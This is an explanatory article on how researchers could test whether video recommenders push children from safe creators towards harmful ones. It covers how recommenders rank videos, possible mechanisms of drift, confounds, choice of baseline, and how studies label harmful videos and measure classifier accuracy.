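# Do video recommendations lead children from safe creators to harmful ones? How the claim can be tested

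## The claim and how a video recommender chooses what comes next

A video recommender is software that chooses which videos a platform offers a viewer next. YouTube, TikTok and Instagram all have one, and a child uses it when they open the app or let the next video play automatically. Many creators (the people and organisations who post videos) make material suitable for small children, but others post violence, sexual content or frightening scenes. Since at least 2013, parents, researchers and regulators have worried that a child who starts with a harmless cartoon will follow suggestions or links, one at a time, to creators whose videos are harmful.

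Kaushal, Saha and colleagues made an early academic version of the claim in *KidsTube* (2016), a study of cartoon videos on YouTube. They mapped the network of accounts that had uploaded or commented on 408 such videos, linking two accounts if one had liked the other's videos, subscribed to the other or saved the other's videos to a playlist. Safe and unsafe accounts appeared in the same tight clusters. They concluded that a child watching a safe creator "could easily move into the space of unsafe content promoters", which included people who posted abusive comments as well as people who uploaded unsafe videos. They predicted this from the shape of the network and did not observe any child making the move. In their separate map of YouTube's suggested videos, links from safe videos to unsafe ones were rare.

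The worry became widely known in 2017 under the name Elsagate, after Elsa, the heroine of Disney's *Frozen*. Elsagate videos showed familiar characters such as Elsa, Spider-Man and Peppa Pig in violent, sexual or frightening scenes, but their titles and thumbnails looked like those of ordinary children's videos. Some got into YouTube Kids, the company's separate app for children. In November 2017 YouTube said that it had closed more than 270 accounts and removed over 150,000 videos, but many disturbing videos stayed up. In May 2019 Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues rechecked the videos that they had labelled by hand as disturbing for toddlers for *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, and found that only 20.5% were gone. The disturbing videos in their set were 942 days old on average. In 2021 and 2022 journalists found similar material built around children's video games.

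Elsagate showed that such videos existed, drew large audiences and got past YouTube's checks. It did not show how children reached them, or whether the children had started with safe creators.

A similar claim about politics is that YouTube's recommendations lead adults from mainstream commentary to extremist channels. Researchers have used much the same methods to test both claims, but a finding about one can't be assumed to hold for the other, because an adult may deliberately look for extreme politics, while a four-year-old who cannot read is choosing among pictures.

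### How a recommender works

YouTube has billions of videos, far too many to score each time someone opens the app, so it chooses recommendations in stages. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes two stages. One model selects a small set of candidate videos, and a second model ranks them.

Candidate videos come largely from co-viewing, the record of which videos the same people watch. YouTube describes this pattern to its creators as "viewers of video A also watched video B". The system can therefore link two videos without assessing their content. If many toddlers who watch a safe cartoon also watch a nasty imitation of it, the system links the two.

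Part of this first stage is now a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. He, Heldt and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, describe the system that Google DeepMind and YouTube built and put into production. It gives every video a short string of codewords, the first from a list of 2,048, the next from a list of 1,024 and so on, computed from the video's text, pictures and sound. Training pulls together the codes of videos that people often watch together and pushes apart the codes of the rest. The language model then takes a viewer's history, written in these codes, and generates the codes of videos that might come next. Its engineers train it on videos that users clicked, by making this quantity as small as possible:

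−r × [log P(c₁) + log P(c₂) + … + log P(c_L)]

The terms c₁ to c_L are the codewords of the clicked video. P is the probability that the model gave to each codeword, given the viewer's history and the codewords before it. The factor r is a reward that engineers assign to the click, and a higher reward trains the model more strongly to offer such a video again. He and colleagues call r "handcrafted", and which videos the model learns to offer depends heavily on what the engineers include in it.

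*GenRec* (2026), a paper on Netflix's ranking system, lists similar language-model recommenders at Spotify and at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. YouTube has partly replaced the software that researchers tested in the 2010s, so the date of every number on this subject matters.

The second stage ranks the candidates. According to *Generate the browsing process for short-video recommendation* (2025), YouTube's 2016 model weighted each watched video by the time the viewer spent on it, so a ten-minute view counted ten times as much as a one-minute view. YouTube now lists three kinds of evidence about a video's performance: whether viewers click on it when it is offered, how long they watch, and whether they report enjoying it, through likes, dislikes and surveys. The company also considers a channel's reputation and quality and uses outside evaluators. The lists don't include weights,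 so an outsider cannot tell from them how many minutes of viewing offset a bad survey answer.

The platform then shows the top few videos and records whether the viewer watches, ignores or dismisses each one, and how long they watch. It uses these records in its next round of predictions.

In an invented example, a child has just finished an episode from a safe cartoon creator, and the first stage has returned four candidate videos. The ranker scores each one by multiplying the predicted chance of a click by the predicted minutes of watching after a click.

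| Candidate | Chance of a click | Minutes if clicked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next official episode | 0.30 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Imitation with a frightening scene | 0.40 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Long song compilation | 0.10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Drawing lesson | 0.08 | 10 | 0.8 |

The official episode ranks first and the imitation second. The score has no term for harm. If children who click the imitation stay for five minutes, its score rises to 2.0 and it ranks first. If they get scared and leave after one minute, its score falls to 0.4 and it ranks last. A rule that halves the score of doubtful videos would lower the 2.0 to 1.0, putting the imitation behind the song compilation. Real rankers use many more inputs, but a harmful video's rank still depends on how the children who see it behave, unless somebody has added a rule about harm.

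### Routes to a video

The recommender's role varies widely with how a child reaches a video. A child can search for one, although the platform orders the results. The recommender selects the videos in each viewer's home feed and feed of short vertical videos (Shorts on YouTube). The next-video suggestion ("Up Next" on YouTube) appears beside or after the current video. Subscriptions and channel pages lead back to creators the child already knows. Children can also follow links from other people, such as those in a friend's message or a creator's playlist or closing screen. YouTube encourages creators to use playlists and closing screens to lead viewers to other videos.

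The feeds also use different information. YouTube says it bases suggestions for the next video mainly on the video now playing, and the homepage mostly on the viewer's watch history. A tester who opens a cartoon in a fresh browser and follows the suggestions beside it learns something about those suggestions but almost nothing about the homepage. A single evening of unsuitable viewing could show up on a child's homepage days later without affecting what appears beside a cartoon.

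### How drift could arise

Several features of this system could produce drift, meaning a rise in the share of harmful material over successive videos or weeks for a viewer who began with safe creators, but nothing in the system makes drift inevitable.

Imitation is the mechanism with the most direct evidence. Papadamou and colleagues compared disturbing videos with suitable ones and found the same characters in the titles, the same popular tags and similar thumbnails. No single one of these features reliably distinguished the two groups. They suspect that uploaders copy these features on purpose to get their videos recommended to toddlers. Disturbing videos also had a higher proportion of likes, which they took as a sign of manipulation. They measured the resemblance but not whether it causes the recommendations, though that is a natural inference for a system that matches on similarity.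 The newer codes might help or hinder such imitations. A video that copies a cartoon's look and sound should get a similar code, but a code computed from more than the title and tags might also reflect content that an innocent thumbnail hides.

Rewarding attention could lead children to harmful videos even without any imitation. A child may click on a startling thumbnail for a video they would not have asked for, and a score based on clicks and minutes watched will count that as a success. Satisfaction surveys are partly meant to correct this, but small children do not fill them in.

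Feedback can also narrow what a child sees. When a child watches an imitation to the end, it enters the watch history. The homepage draws on that history and shows more imitations, which makes the child more likely to watch another. This loop would explain why a child keeps seeing harmful videos, but not how the child came to see the first one.

The most speculative mechanism is a change in the child's tastes. A ranker that optimises only for the next click treats the viewer's preferences as fixed. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) reports a live experiment on YouTube that compared the existing system, which scored videos by expected immediate engagement, with one that maximised total expected engagement over a span of days. The new system multiplied later viewing by γ^((t₂ − t₁)/c), where t₁ and t₂ are the times of two visits and c sets how quickly that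 weight falls. With γ at 0.9 and c at one day, an hour of viewing two days from now counts as 0.81 of an hour today.

In the example of the invented child, a short-sighted ranker offers the official episode because its score is 1.8 and the imitation's is 1.6. But if a child who has acquired a taste for the imitations watches 20 minutes a day instead of 15, that adds 35 minutes over a week before discounting, far more than the 0.2 minutes lost on the first suggestion. A ranker that adds up the whole week could therefore score higher by offering the imitation, even if nobody intended this. Offering the imitation could also reduce total viewing, since a frightened child may stop watching and a parent may delete the app. The 2019 experiment shows that YouTube tried a system with the longer horizon, but it is not evidence that the system changed anyone's tastes, let alone a child's.

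### What works against drift

Recommending popular videos tends to favour safe ones, at least for cartoons. Kaushal and colleagues found that unsafe uploaders had fewer subscribers, views, likes and comments than safe ones. In the searches that Papadamou and colleagues ran for Elsagate material, the suitable videos had substantially more views than the disturbing ones. A recommender that learns from co-viewing has more data on popular videos and is more likely to suggest them. The Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, found that chains of YouTube recommendations tended to lead to more popular videos. But harmful videos can also be popular, and many Elsagate videos had hundreds of thousands of views.

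Platforms also add their own rules. YouTube says that it reduces recommendations of "borderline content", material that comes close to breaking its rules. Viewers can mark a video "not interested" or block a channel from future suggestions, though these controls are more useful to a watchful parent than to a toddler. A mode that shrinks the catalogue is stronger than either measure, because a video outside the catalogue cannot become a candidate for recommendation.

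### Children's modes and teenage protections in late 2026

YouTube's *A decade of building for teens and families* (2026) describes the three arrangements YouTube offers by age. One is YouTube Kids, a separate app for children up to 12 with a curated library and no public comments. Parents choose among three settings in the app: Preschool for ages 4 and under, Younger for 5 to 8, and Older for 9 to 12.

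The next step up is a supervised account on ordinary YouTube, for children under 13 in most countries, which also has three content settings. "Explore" roughly matches film and television ratings for viewers of 9 and over, "Explore more" matches ratings for 13 and over, and "Most of YouTube" allows nearly everything except videos marked 18+ and some others that YouTube judges unsuitable for supervised viewers. Automated systems sort the videos, and YouTube tells parents that these systems "will make mistakes". "Explore" also allows non-graphic violence in cartoons, so a video could follow the platform's rules and still count as harmful in a study of toddlers. Supervised children's accounts reached the Middle East and Turkey only in July 2026, as Arab News' *YouTube rolls out supervised children's accounts to MENA and Turkiye* (2026) reported.

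Teenagers aged 13 to 17 can watch everything on YouTube except age-restricted videos, even under supervision. The protections at this age mainly affect how videos follow one another and how long teenagers watch. Autoplay, which starts the next video without a tap, is off by default for everyone under 18, and reminders to take a break or go to bed are on. Parents who supervise an account can set a daily limit on the Shorts feed, down to zero minutes. YouTube also says that its recommender breaks "negative viewing loops" on subjects that could do harm through repetition, such as comparing bodies. This rule targets feedback that narrows what a viewer is shown. Google says in *Empowering Canadian Families* that new principles, which it drew up with child development experts, steer teenagers' recommendations towards age-appropriate and enriching videos.

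Instagram, whose Teen Accounts for ages 13 to 17 have stricter default settings, went further in December 2026 and began to let American teenagers switch recommendations off. The option was live by 4 December, according to Bell (2026), in *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*, quotes the platform's help page as saying that the teenager's home feed, short-video feed or both will show only accounts that he or she follows, in order of posting, and that supervising parents can make this the default. The teenager can still open the algorithmic feed. The option removes the recommender's suggestions but not harmful creators whom the teenager already follows.

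The change came out of a court settlement that Meta, Instagram's owner, reached with American state attorneys general in August 2026. TikTok settled with Alabama a month later. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found similar-looking product changes in both agreements, some in identical words. In November TikTok announced more tools for parents, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls*. YouTube has not joined Meta's settlement. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, rejected the idea, saying YouTube already had safeguards, according to Daily Sabah's *YouTube CEO rejects joining Meta child safety settlement* (2026).

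The protections that platforms list do not always work. Priyadarshini (2026), in *TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, and YouTube are failing kids with broken safety features*, reported on a study that tested 86 child safety features across the four platforms and found more than half broken, hard to find or missing. The age settings also depend on the account, so a six-year-old using a parent's account gets an adult's catalogue and a homepage built from the parent's history.

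## What would count as drift, and what else could look like it

A parent who says that YouTube led a child to harmful videos could be making any of four claims. The first is exposure, which means the child saw at least one harmful video. The second is stickiness, which means that after one harmful video, the next was likely to be harmful too. The third is drift, which means the child began with safe creators and the share of harmful videos in what they watched then rose. The fourth and strongest claim is that the recommender caused the drift, so the share would have risen less, or not at all, if the platform had chosen videos differently.

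Researchers also conflate these claims. Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022), in *Systematic review*, assessed 23 studies of YouTube's recommender and judged that 14 of them implicated it in "facilitating" paths to problematic content. They count a suggestion as facilitating whether it leads to a harmful video from a harmless channel or from another harmful video, but only the first kind can start a child drifting. Four of the 23 studies concerned children. In one of these, Kaushal and colleagues mapped suggested videos and found many links between unsafe videos but few from safe videos to unsafe ones, which is evidence of stickiness and, if anything, against drift.

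### Measuring drift

Let h(t) be the chance that the t-th video is harmful for a child who began with safe creators. If h(5) is 0.01, one in a hundred such children gets a harmful video as their fifth. Drift means h(t) rises with t. In a study that lasts months, t can count weeks instead, and h(t) is then the share of that week's viewing that is harmful.

Exposure needs no rise at all. If every video has the same chance p of being harmful, the chance of meeting at least one in k videos is

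1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.5%, the chance of having seen at least one harmful video is 4.9% after ten videos, 39% after a hundred and 78% after three hundred, which a child who watches ten a day will reach in a month. Most children in a survey could therefore report having seen something harmful even if h(t) is flat. The formula assumes that harmful videos turn up independently. If they come in clusters, fewer children will have seen one at the same overall rate, and the formula will overstate how many have.

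Stickiness can produce a rise, but a small one that soon stops. Suppose, as an invented case, that the chance of a harmful video is 0.5% after a safe video and 50% after a harmful one. Then

h(t+1) = 0.005 × (1 − h(t)) + 0.5 × h(t)

The first video is safe, so h(1) is zero. The next values are 0.5% and 0.75%, and by the seventh video the curve has almost levelled off at just under 1%. Some of this rise comes from the choice of starting point, because a session that begins with a video picked for its safety can only get worse. A tester should leave out the first video and check whether the curve keeps rising after the early steps.

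An average curve can also hide a few badly affected children. If 97 children out of 100 stay at 0.5% while three climb to 20%, the average rises only to about 1.1%. A study should therefore report how many children drift as well as the average.

### How the claims come apart in practice

The clearest examples come from studies of adults and political extremism. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, recorded the browsing of 1,181 American adults in 2020, including the recommendations YouTube showed them. They looked for visits to channels that experts had classed as extremist, or as "alternative", a milder category. They then added conditions one at a time until the remaining visits matched the popular idea of a "rabbit hole".

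| Conditions met so far | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| And the step led to a more extreme kind of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| And the viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| And the viewer subscribed to no channel of that kind | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Anyone quoting this study could choose 7.3%, 3.0%, or the 15% of participants who watched an alternative channel by any route. Nearly half (47.9%) of the recommendations beside videos from alternative channels pointed to another such channel, but Chen and colleagues found no trend towards these channels in longer sessions. Even their strictest count covers only single steps, so it shows that some people took a step towards more extreme material but not that they kept going.

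The Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, published a study with a rule closer to drift. The study, *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, distinguishes an echo chamber, a fixed state in which a viewer sees a narrow range of material, from a rabbit hole, the process of getting there. Its 527 participants, all YouTube users, each clicked through 20 recommendations, always choosing the one at an assigned position in the list. Fourteen users, about 3%, ended with recommendations that were both very narrow and more extreme than 95% of all those collected.

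Drift can also occur without any sign that the recommender caused it. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019) found that many people who had commented only on milder political channels later commented on more extreme ones. But when the researchers followed YouTube's recommendations, they could reach the most extreme channels through recommended channels but not through recommended videos. They saw only a tiny fraction of the recommendations YouTube had made over the years, so earlier recommendations could still have contributed to the drift.

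A brief spike in harmful videos is not drift either. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) ran test accounts with declared ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden. When the accounts searched for harmful subjects, 35–56% of the videos returned were harmful. When they went back to scrolling, the harmful share of the feed was within a few percentage points of its level before the search. The AI model that labelled the videos agreed only moderately with human labellers, but the same model labelled the videos from before, during and after the searches.

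### The causal quantity

To say that the recommender caused harmful viewing is to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. For a given kind of child, the effect at step k is

Δ(k) = h_R(k) − h_B(k)

where h_R is the curve under the actual recommender R and h_B is the curve under a baseline B, some other way of choosing videos. "The same kind of child" means the same age, tastes and starting video. If 3% of twentieth videos are harmful under the recommender and 2% under the baseline, the effect at step 20 is one percentage point.

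The recommender has caused drift only if Δ(k) grows with k. If the harmful share stays at 2% under the recommender and 1% under the baseline, the recommender doubles that share but causes no drift. Drift can also occur without the recommender causing it, if the harmful share rises by the same amount under both.

Counting clicks on recommendations does not measure this difference. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) describe an Amazon shopper who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. The shopper probably wanted winter clothes anyway and might have searched for a hat. To estimate how often this happens, they looked for products whose visitors suddenly surged while direct visits to the products recommended beside them stayed constant. They could then attribute extra clicks through to the recommended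 products to the recommendation. Across more than 4,000 products with such surges, they estimated that at least 75% of visits through recommendations would probably have happened anyway.

The same goes for a child who taps the next episode of a favourite cartoon but would otherwise have found it on the channel's page. But the 75% figure comes from shoppers, most of whom can type what they want. A four-year-old who cannot search has fewer other ways to reach a video, so the recommender may well cause a larger share of that child's clicks.

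### Compared with what?

In *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) ask, "amplified relative to what?" The choice of baseline can change the size of the effect and even its sign.

The results of random choice depend on the catalogue. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports tests on a set of films and a set of fan fiction, both with content warnings such as "blood/gore". Among the films, where warnings were sparse, random choice gave people fewer works with warnings than their own histories contained. In the fan fiction, where warnings were common, random choice raised the share of works with warnings more than the personalised recommender did. The same video recommender would likewise look very different depending on whether it was compared with a random draw from all of YouTube or from YouTube Kids.

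Showing the newest posts first is a natural baseline on X, formerly Twitter, which offers a feed of followed accounts in order of posting. When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it left 1% of users on the old one, and researchers later compared the two groups. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes a similar comparison with test accounts, in which 0% means that a kind of content is equally common in both feeds. But showing the newest posts first favours accounts that post often and provides no defence against spam, as Stray and colleagues point out. On YouTube, a list of every new upload would be useless. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) likewise concludes that neither YouTube nor Netflix has a natural baseline of this kind.

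A subscriptions-only feed is a more realistic baseline for a child, since Instagram now lets American teenagers choose something like it. But the recommender may have helped to build the subscription list. If it offered a child a harmful channel in March and the child subscribed, a comparison in June will count that channel as part of the baseline. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* simulates this problem. A ranker favoured some of 100 otherwise identical accounts for 50 rounds, and users followed some of the accounts they saw. The researchers then measured the ranker's current favouritism by comparing it with a newest-first feed of followed accounts. When only a little favouritism remained, the comparison made the favoured accounts look disadvantaged.

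Using search alone as the comparison can reverse the answer, depending on the search terms. In Saffari and Pierri's test, 9–44% of the feed was harmful before the searches, so a recommender would usually look protective compared with the results a teenager gets by searching for harmful subjects, but might look dangerous compared with the results a parent gets by searching for a cartoon by name for a toddler.

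Some researchers use a viewer with no history as the baseline. *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (Le Merrer, Tredan and Yesilkanat, 2023) defines a rabbit hole as a quick departure from what the platform recommends to a fresh profile. This definition isolates the effect of personalisation, but it misses harmful videos that the platform recommends to everyone.

The result depends on the viewer's behaviour as well as on the baseline. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) simulated a recommender that suggests what similar users have consumed. Their baseline was a user who picks from the whole catalogue according to taste. When simulated users who had begun with a far-right item clicked at random, the far-right share of their recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. When users followed their tastes, they never chose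 extreme items more often than under the baseline. A toddler who taps the brightest picture may behave more like the random clicker than an adult does, but a simulation of political tastes can't show that.

The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. A parent thinking of turning off autoplay needs to know what the child would pick unaided. A regulator considering a ban on recommendations to minors needs a comparison with a feed of followed accounts, and an engineer testing a safety rule needs one with the same recommender without the rule. Readers cannot interpret a reported effect unless the study names its baseline.

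### Other causes of the same pattern

Self-selection is the most familiar confound. Suppose a nine-year-old hears about a frightening game at school and searches for videos of it. The child's watch history will show cartoons followed by horror, just as it would if the recommender had suggested the horror videos unprompted. The Brookings researchers note that a watch history mixes what the platform offered with what the viewer chose. In Chen and colleagues' study of adults, 92.9% of views of alternative channels came from people who subscribed to at least one such channel.

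As children grow older, they slowly watch more videos that would be unsuitable for a toddler. A child who watches counting songs at four may watch superhero fights at eight, and a study that applies a toddler's standard throughout will record drift. If the study instead applies the standard for the child's current age, the rule loosens each year and could conceal a real rise. Platforms also show different videos to users of different ages. In Saffari and Pierri's passive scrolling, the share of videos in categories that TikTok restricts to adults was 8.6% for Swedish accounts with a declared age of 13 and 24.5% for those with a declared age of 40. In Italy, the shares were 17.2% and 26.7%.

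Shared devices mix two people's viewing. If a five-year-old uses the family tablet after breakfast and a twelve-year-old brother uses it after dinner, the account's records seem to show one viewer moving from nursery rhymes to violent games. The brother's videos may also affect what the recommender offers the five-year-old the next morning, so part of this pattern may be a real effect of the recommender.

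Children can reach videos through friends' links rather than recommendations. A ten-year-old might open a link from a group chat and then return to cartoons. In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 683 Chinese adolescents aged 12 to 17. Between 45.7% and 65.6% of them, depending on the group, shared videos with peers. The team found harmful videos on Douyin and Kwai, two Chinese short-video apps, and a third of the comments on those videos tagged another user. Friends may also watch the same things because they are alike, which is a separate difficulty for studies of social networks.

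Creators change what they post, so the harmful share of a child's viewing can rise without the child following any new link. For example, a six-year-old might subscribe to a boy who reviews toys and, three years later, be watching him play horror games. A study that gives each channel one permanent label will miss this change. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) labelled videos by channel in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* and acknowledged that the label is an imperfect guide to any single video.

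Policy changes can create or hide a trend. Zhou and colleagues ran two teenage test accounts through a Chinese government crackdown in September 2025. Between July and October, the share of recommendations that were harmful fell from 14.64% to 2.90% on one account and from 12.92% to 3.14% on the other. A study of real children over those months could have found them moving towards safer videos even if their own habits were getting worse.

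Deleted videos can make a child's viewing seem to drift toward harmful content when it hasn't. Suppose a researcher collects a girl's watch history in January and looks up each video to label it. The researcher can't label harmful videos that the platform has since deleted, and the platform has had more time to delete the older ones. Zhou and colleagues found that 38.33% of the harmful videos they had collected on Kwai in June were still up after six months, compared with 95.90% of those collected in December after one month. If 5% of the girl's viewing was harmful in both months and all the safe videos were still up, then at those rates harmful videos would make up 2.0% of what the researcher could label from June and 4.8% from December. Hosseinmardi and colleagues could not retrieve 20.1% of the videos in their data and had to estimate the missing labels from what people watched before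 and after.

### Telling the explanations apart

Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied the browsing of 309,813 Americans and set out in advance what they would expect to find under two explanations for radical viewing. If the recommender was responsible, people should watch more radical material on YouTube than elsewhere, reach it mostly from other videos, and watch more of it towards the end of long sessions. If outside influences were responsible, people's tastes on and off YouTube should match, they should reach radical videos mostly from searches and other websites, and their radical viewing should not rise within sessions. The table extends this reasoning to children.

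| Explanation | Timing of the rise | Source of the clicks | Response to a changed recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender's push | Builds within sessions or over weeks of use | Suggestions, feeds and autoplay | Rise shrinks or grows |
| Self-selection | Soon after a new interest begins | Searches, subscriptions, channel pages | Small; the child looks elsewhere |
| Growing older | Over months and years | Any | Small, among children of the same age |
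| Shared device | Sudden, at certain hours | Any, but unlike the child's usual mix | Sibling's own choices persist |
| Friends' links | Short bursts after messages | Messages and other apps | First video persists; repeats may shrink |
| Creator changes | When the creator changes, for all its viewers | Subscriptions and familiar channels | Small for loyal viewers |
| Policy change | On one date, for many children at once | Any | Both groups shift on the same date |
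| Removed videos | Oldest records look safest | Any | Same false rise in both groups |

If a child's viewing of harmful videos rises within one evening, growing older cannot be the cause, and a creator's gradual change is unlikely to be. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no such rise for far-right videos, but 80% of their sessions consisted of a single video and so could not have shown one. A test that looks for a rise within a session could also miss a homepage that worsened over several weeks.

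Where a click came from is weaker evidence, whether it points towards recommendations or away from them. The shoppers studied by Sharma and colleagues often clicked on recommendations for things they would have found anyway, while a click on a subscription may result from a recommendation made months earlier. The most direct test is to change the recommender for some children and not for others, provided that the two groups are otherwise alike and researchers label both groups' videos in the same way.

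The explanations can also combine. Suppose a friend sends two similar children a link to the same harmful video, and both watch it. One child has the usual recommender and watches four more harmful videos that week. The other has a feed of only the channels they subscribe to and watches one more. The friend's link accounts for the first video in each case, and the recommender's effect, compared with the subscription feed, is three additional videos.

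## Deciding which videos and creators are harmful

Researchers who study drift have to label every video as harmful or harmless, and they have drawn that line in very different places. Kaushal and colleagues checked 408 cartoon videos only for graphic nudity and abusive language in the dialogue, and marked 124 (30%) unsafe. A cartoon stabbing with no nudity or abusive language would have been marked safe. They marked a comment unsafe if it contained any word from a list of bad words, which flagged 1,814 of 21,268 comments. This method flags harmless uses of the listed words and misses cruel comments that use only ordinary words.

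Papadamou and colleagues wrote a broader rule for children aged 1 to 5. They sorted 4,797 videos into four classes based on whether each video was aimed at toddlers and whether its content was unsuitable.

| | Acceptable content | Unsuitable content |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at toddlers | "Suitable": 1,513 | "Disturbing": 929 |
| Not aimed at toddlers | "Irrelevant": 1,936 | "Restricted": 419 |

The two rows use different standards. A video aimed at toddlers counts as disturbing if it would get any American film rating above G (general audiences), and frightening characters, injections or children hitting each other are enough. A video aimed at anyone else counts as restricted only if it would be rated R or NC-17, the two strictest ratings. A PG-13 gaming video is therefore "irrelevant", and the researchers later counted irrelevant videos as appropriate. As a result, they would not count a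 three-year-old's move from nursery rhymes to PG-13 games as drift.

Whether mild cases count can affect the results even more than the choice of categories. Radesky, Bridgewater and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Content Recommendations on a Video-Sharing Platform Used by Children*, coded 2,880 thumbnails that YouTube recommended after searches popular with school-aged children. They scored each feature 0 if absent, 1 if mild or implied and 2 if clear. Creepy or disturbing images appeared in 44.6% of thumbnails counting mild cases, but in 15.3% counting only clear ones. For violence, danger and pranks, the figures were 40.6% and 9.7%. That category included any weapon, as well as lava, which is common in video games. Thumbnails show what a child is choosing from, but the videos themselves may be better or worse.

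Zhou and colleagues counted a video as harmful if it featured or targeted adolescents and posed a foreseeable risk of harm in one of nine categories based on Chinese regulations. The categories range from self-injury and sexualised images of minors to bizarre but physically safe challenges. Because studies use such different rules, a higher percentage of harmful videos in one study than in another is weak evidence of which children are in more danger.

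### Not made for children, but not harmful

TikTok has a restricted version for American users under 13, with no search, comments or messages. In *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids*, Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2025) collected 485 different videos from it. Two researchers then answered six yes-or-no questions about each video. Four questions, based on American children's privacy law, were about whether the video was directed at children, for example through its characters or activities. One was about other advertising, and one was about sexual, violent, obscene, scary or mature content.

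Of the videos in the study, 401 (83%) were not directed at children. Many of these showed nature, scenery or pets. Only nine videos (1.9%) contained inappropriate material, and none of them was directed at children. Counting every video "not made for children" as harmful would have put the harmful share at 83% instead of about 2%. A feed that moves from cartoons to mountain scenery has not drifted in the sense used here.

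de Water (2025), in *Keep It PG or Let It Go?*, gives similar examples from the preschool setting of YouTube Kids, including videos about complex numbers and stock splits. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. All 929 of the disturbing videos in Papadamou and colleagues' set were aimed at toddlers, so a label saying that a video is for children does not show that it is safe.

### How far people agree

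Researchers usually report agreement between labellers as kappa, which removes the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of videos on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 videos harmful. If they chose those 10 at random, they would still agree on about 82 videos, nearly all of them marked harmless. If they actually agree on 92, kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56, which is much less impressive than 92% agreement.

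Two of the researchers and one of 76 students labelled each video in Papadamou and colleagues' study. Agreement among all the labellers, measured by kappa, was 0.60, conventionally considered moderate, and agreement between the two researchers alone was 0.69. The team used the majority label and dropped the 4% of videos on which all three labellers disagreed. Those were probably the hardest videos to classify, and a real feed also contains videos like them.

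Zhou and colleagues report a kappa above 0.90, after a four-hour training session and weekly meetings to settle difficult cases. But they calculated it on 1,755 videos that were all harmful, so it mainly shows that their three coders agreed about the kind of harm. Coders may find it harder to agree on whether a video is harmful at all.

### Accuracy, precision and recall

People can't watch hundreds of thousands of videos, so researchers train software, called a classifier, on hand-labelled videos and use it to label the rest. They measure its accuracy (the share of all videos it labels correctly), precision (the share of videos it labels harmful that really are), and recall (the share of harmful videos it labels harmful).

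The percentages that Kaushal and colleagues published for their best classifier match a test on 49 videos, 21 of them unsafe. The classifier flagged 18 videos, of which 16 were unsafe, so precision was 16/18, or 89%. It missed five unsafe videos, so recall was 16/21, or 76%. It labelled 42 of the 49 videos correctly, for an accuracy of 86%. One more mistake would have lowered accuracy by two percentage points.

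Accuracy is the least useful of the three when harm is rare. If 1% of videos are harmful, software that calls everything safe is 99% accurate and has a recall of zero. Papadamou and colleagues trained a classifier that was right only 64.0% of the time with four classes, so they merged the classes into "appropriate" and "inappropriate" and reached 84.3% accuracy. Calling every video appropriate would have been 71.9% accurate on the same set.

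The information the software receives also limits it. Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, used the language model GPT-4o to label more than 7,000 videos from their written descriptions alone. They checked it on 100 videos, 41 of which human labellers had judged harmful. Its precision, the share of flagged videos that the human labellers also judged harmful, was 59%, compared with 41% if it had flagged all 100. A model that processed the videos themselves did no better, with a precision of 58%.

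Figueira and colleagues ran an automated text check on the descriptions of their nine inappropriate videos and found no problems. The inappropriate content was mostly in song lyrics. Newer language models are much stronger, but they also can't detect lyrics that a description leaves out.

Zhou and colleagues' classifier, part of a system called PHTV-Scout, uses each video's frames, title, audio transcript and on-screen text. They trained it on 3,160 hand-labelled videos, and it caught 92% of the harmful videos in a test. Claude Opus 4.1, a general-purpose model from 2025, caught 31% when given written instructions but no labelled examples.

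### When harm is rare

That test used 350 videos, half of them harmful. PHTV-Scout caught 161 of the 175 harmful videos and wrongly flagged 6 of the 175 harmless ones. Its accuracy was 94.29% and its precision, 161 out of 167, was 96.41%. Precision depends on how common harm is:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of videos that are harmful, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless videos that the classifier flags. In the table, r stays at 92% and f at 3.43%, as in the test, and only π changes.

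| Harmful share | Harmful videos in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,600 | 171 | 96% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 920 | 309 | 75% |
| 3% | 300 | 276 | 333 | 45% |
| 1% | 100 | 92 | 339 | 21% |

When only 1% of videos are harmful, about four in five flags are wrong. The classifier's error rates are the same as before, but there are far more harmless videos for it to flag by mistake.

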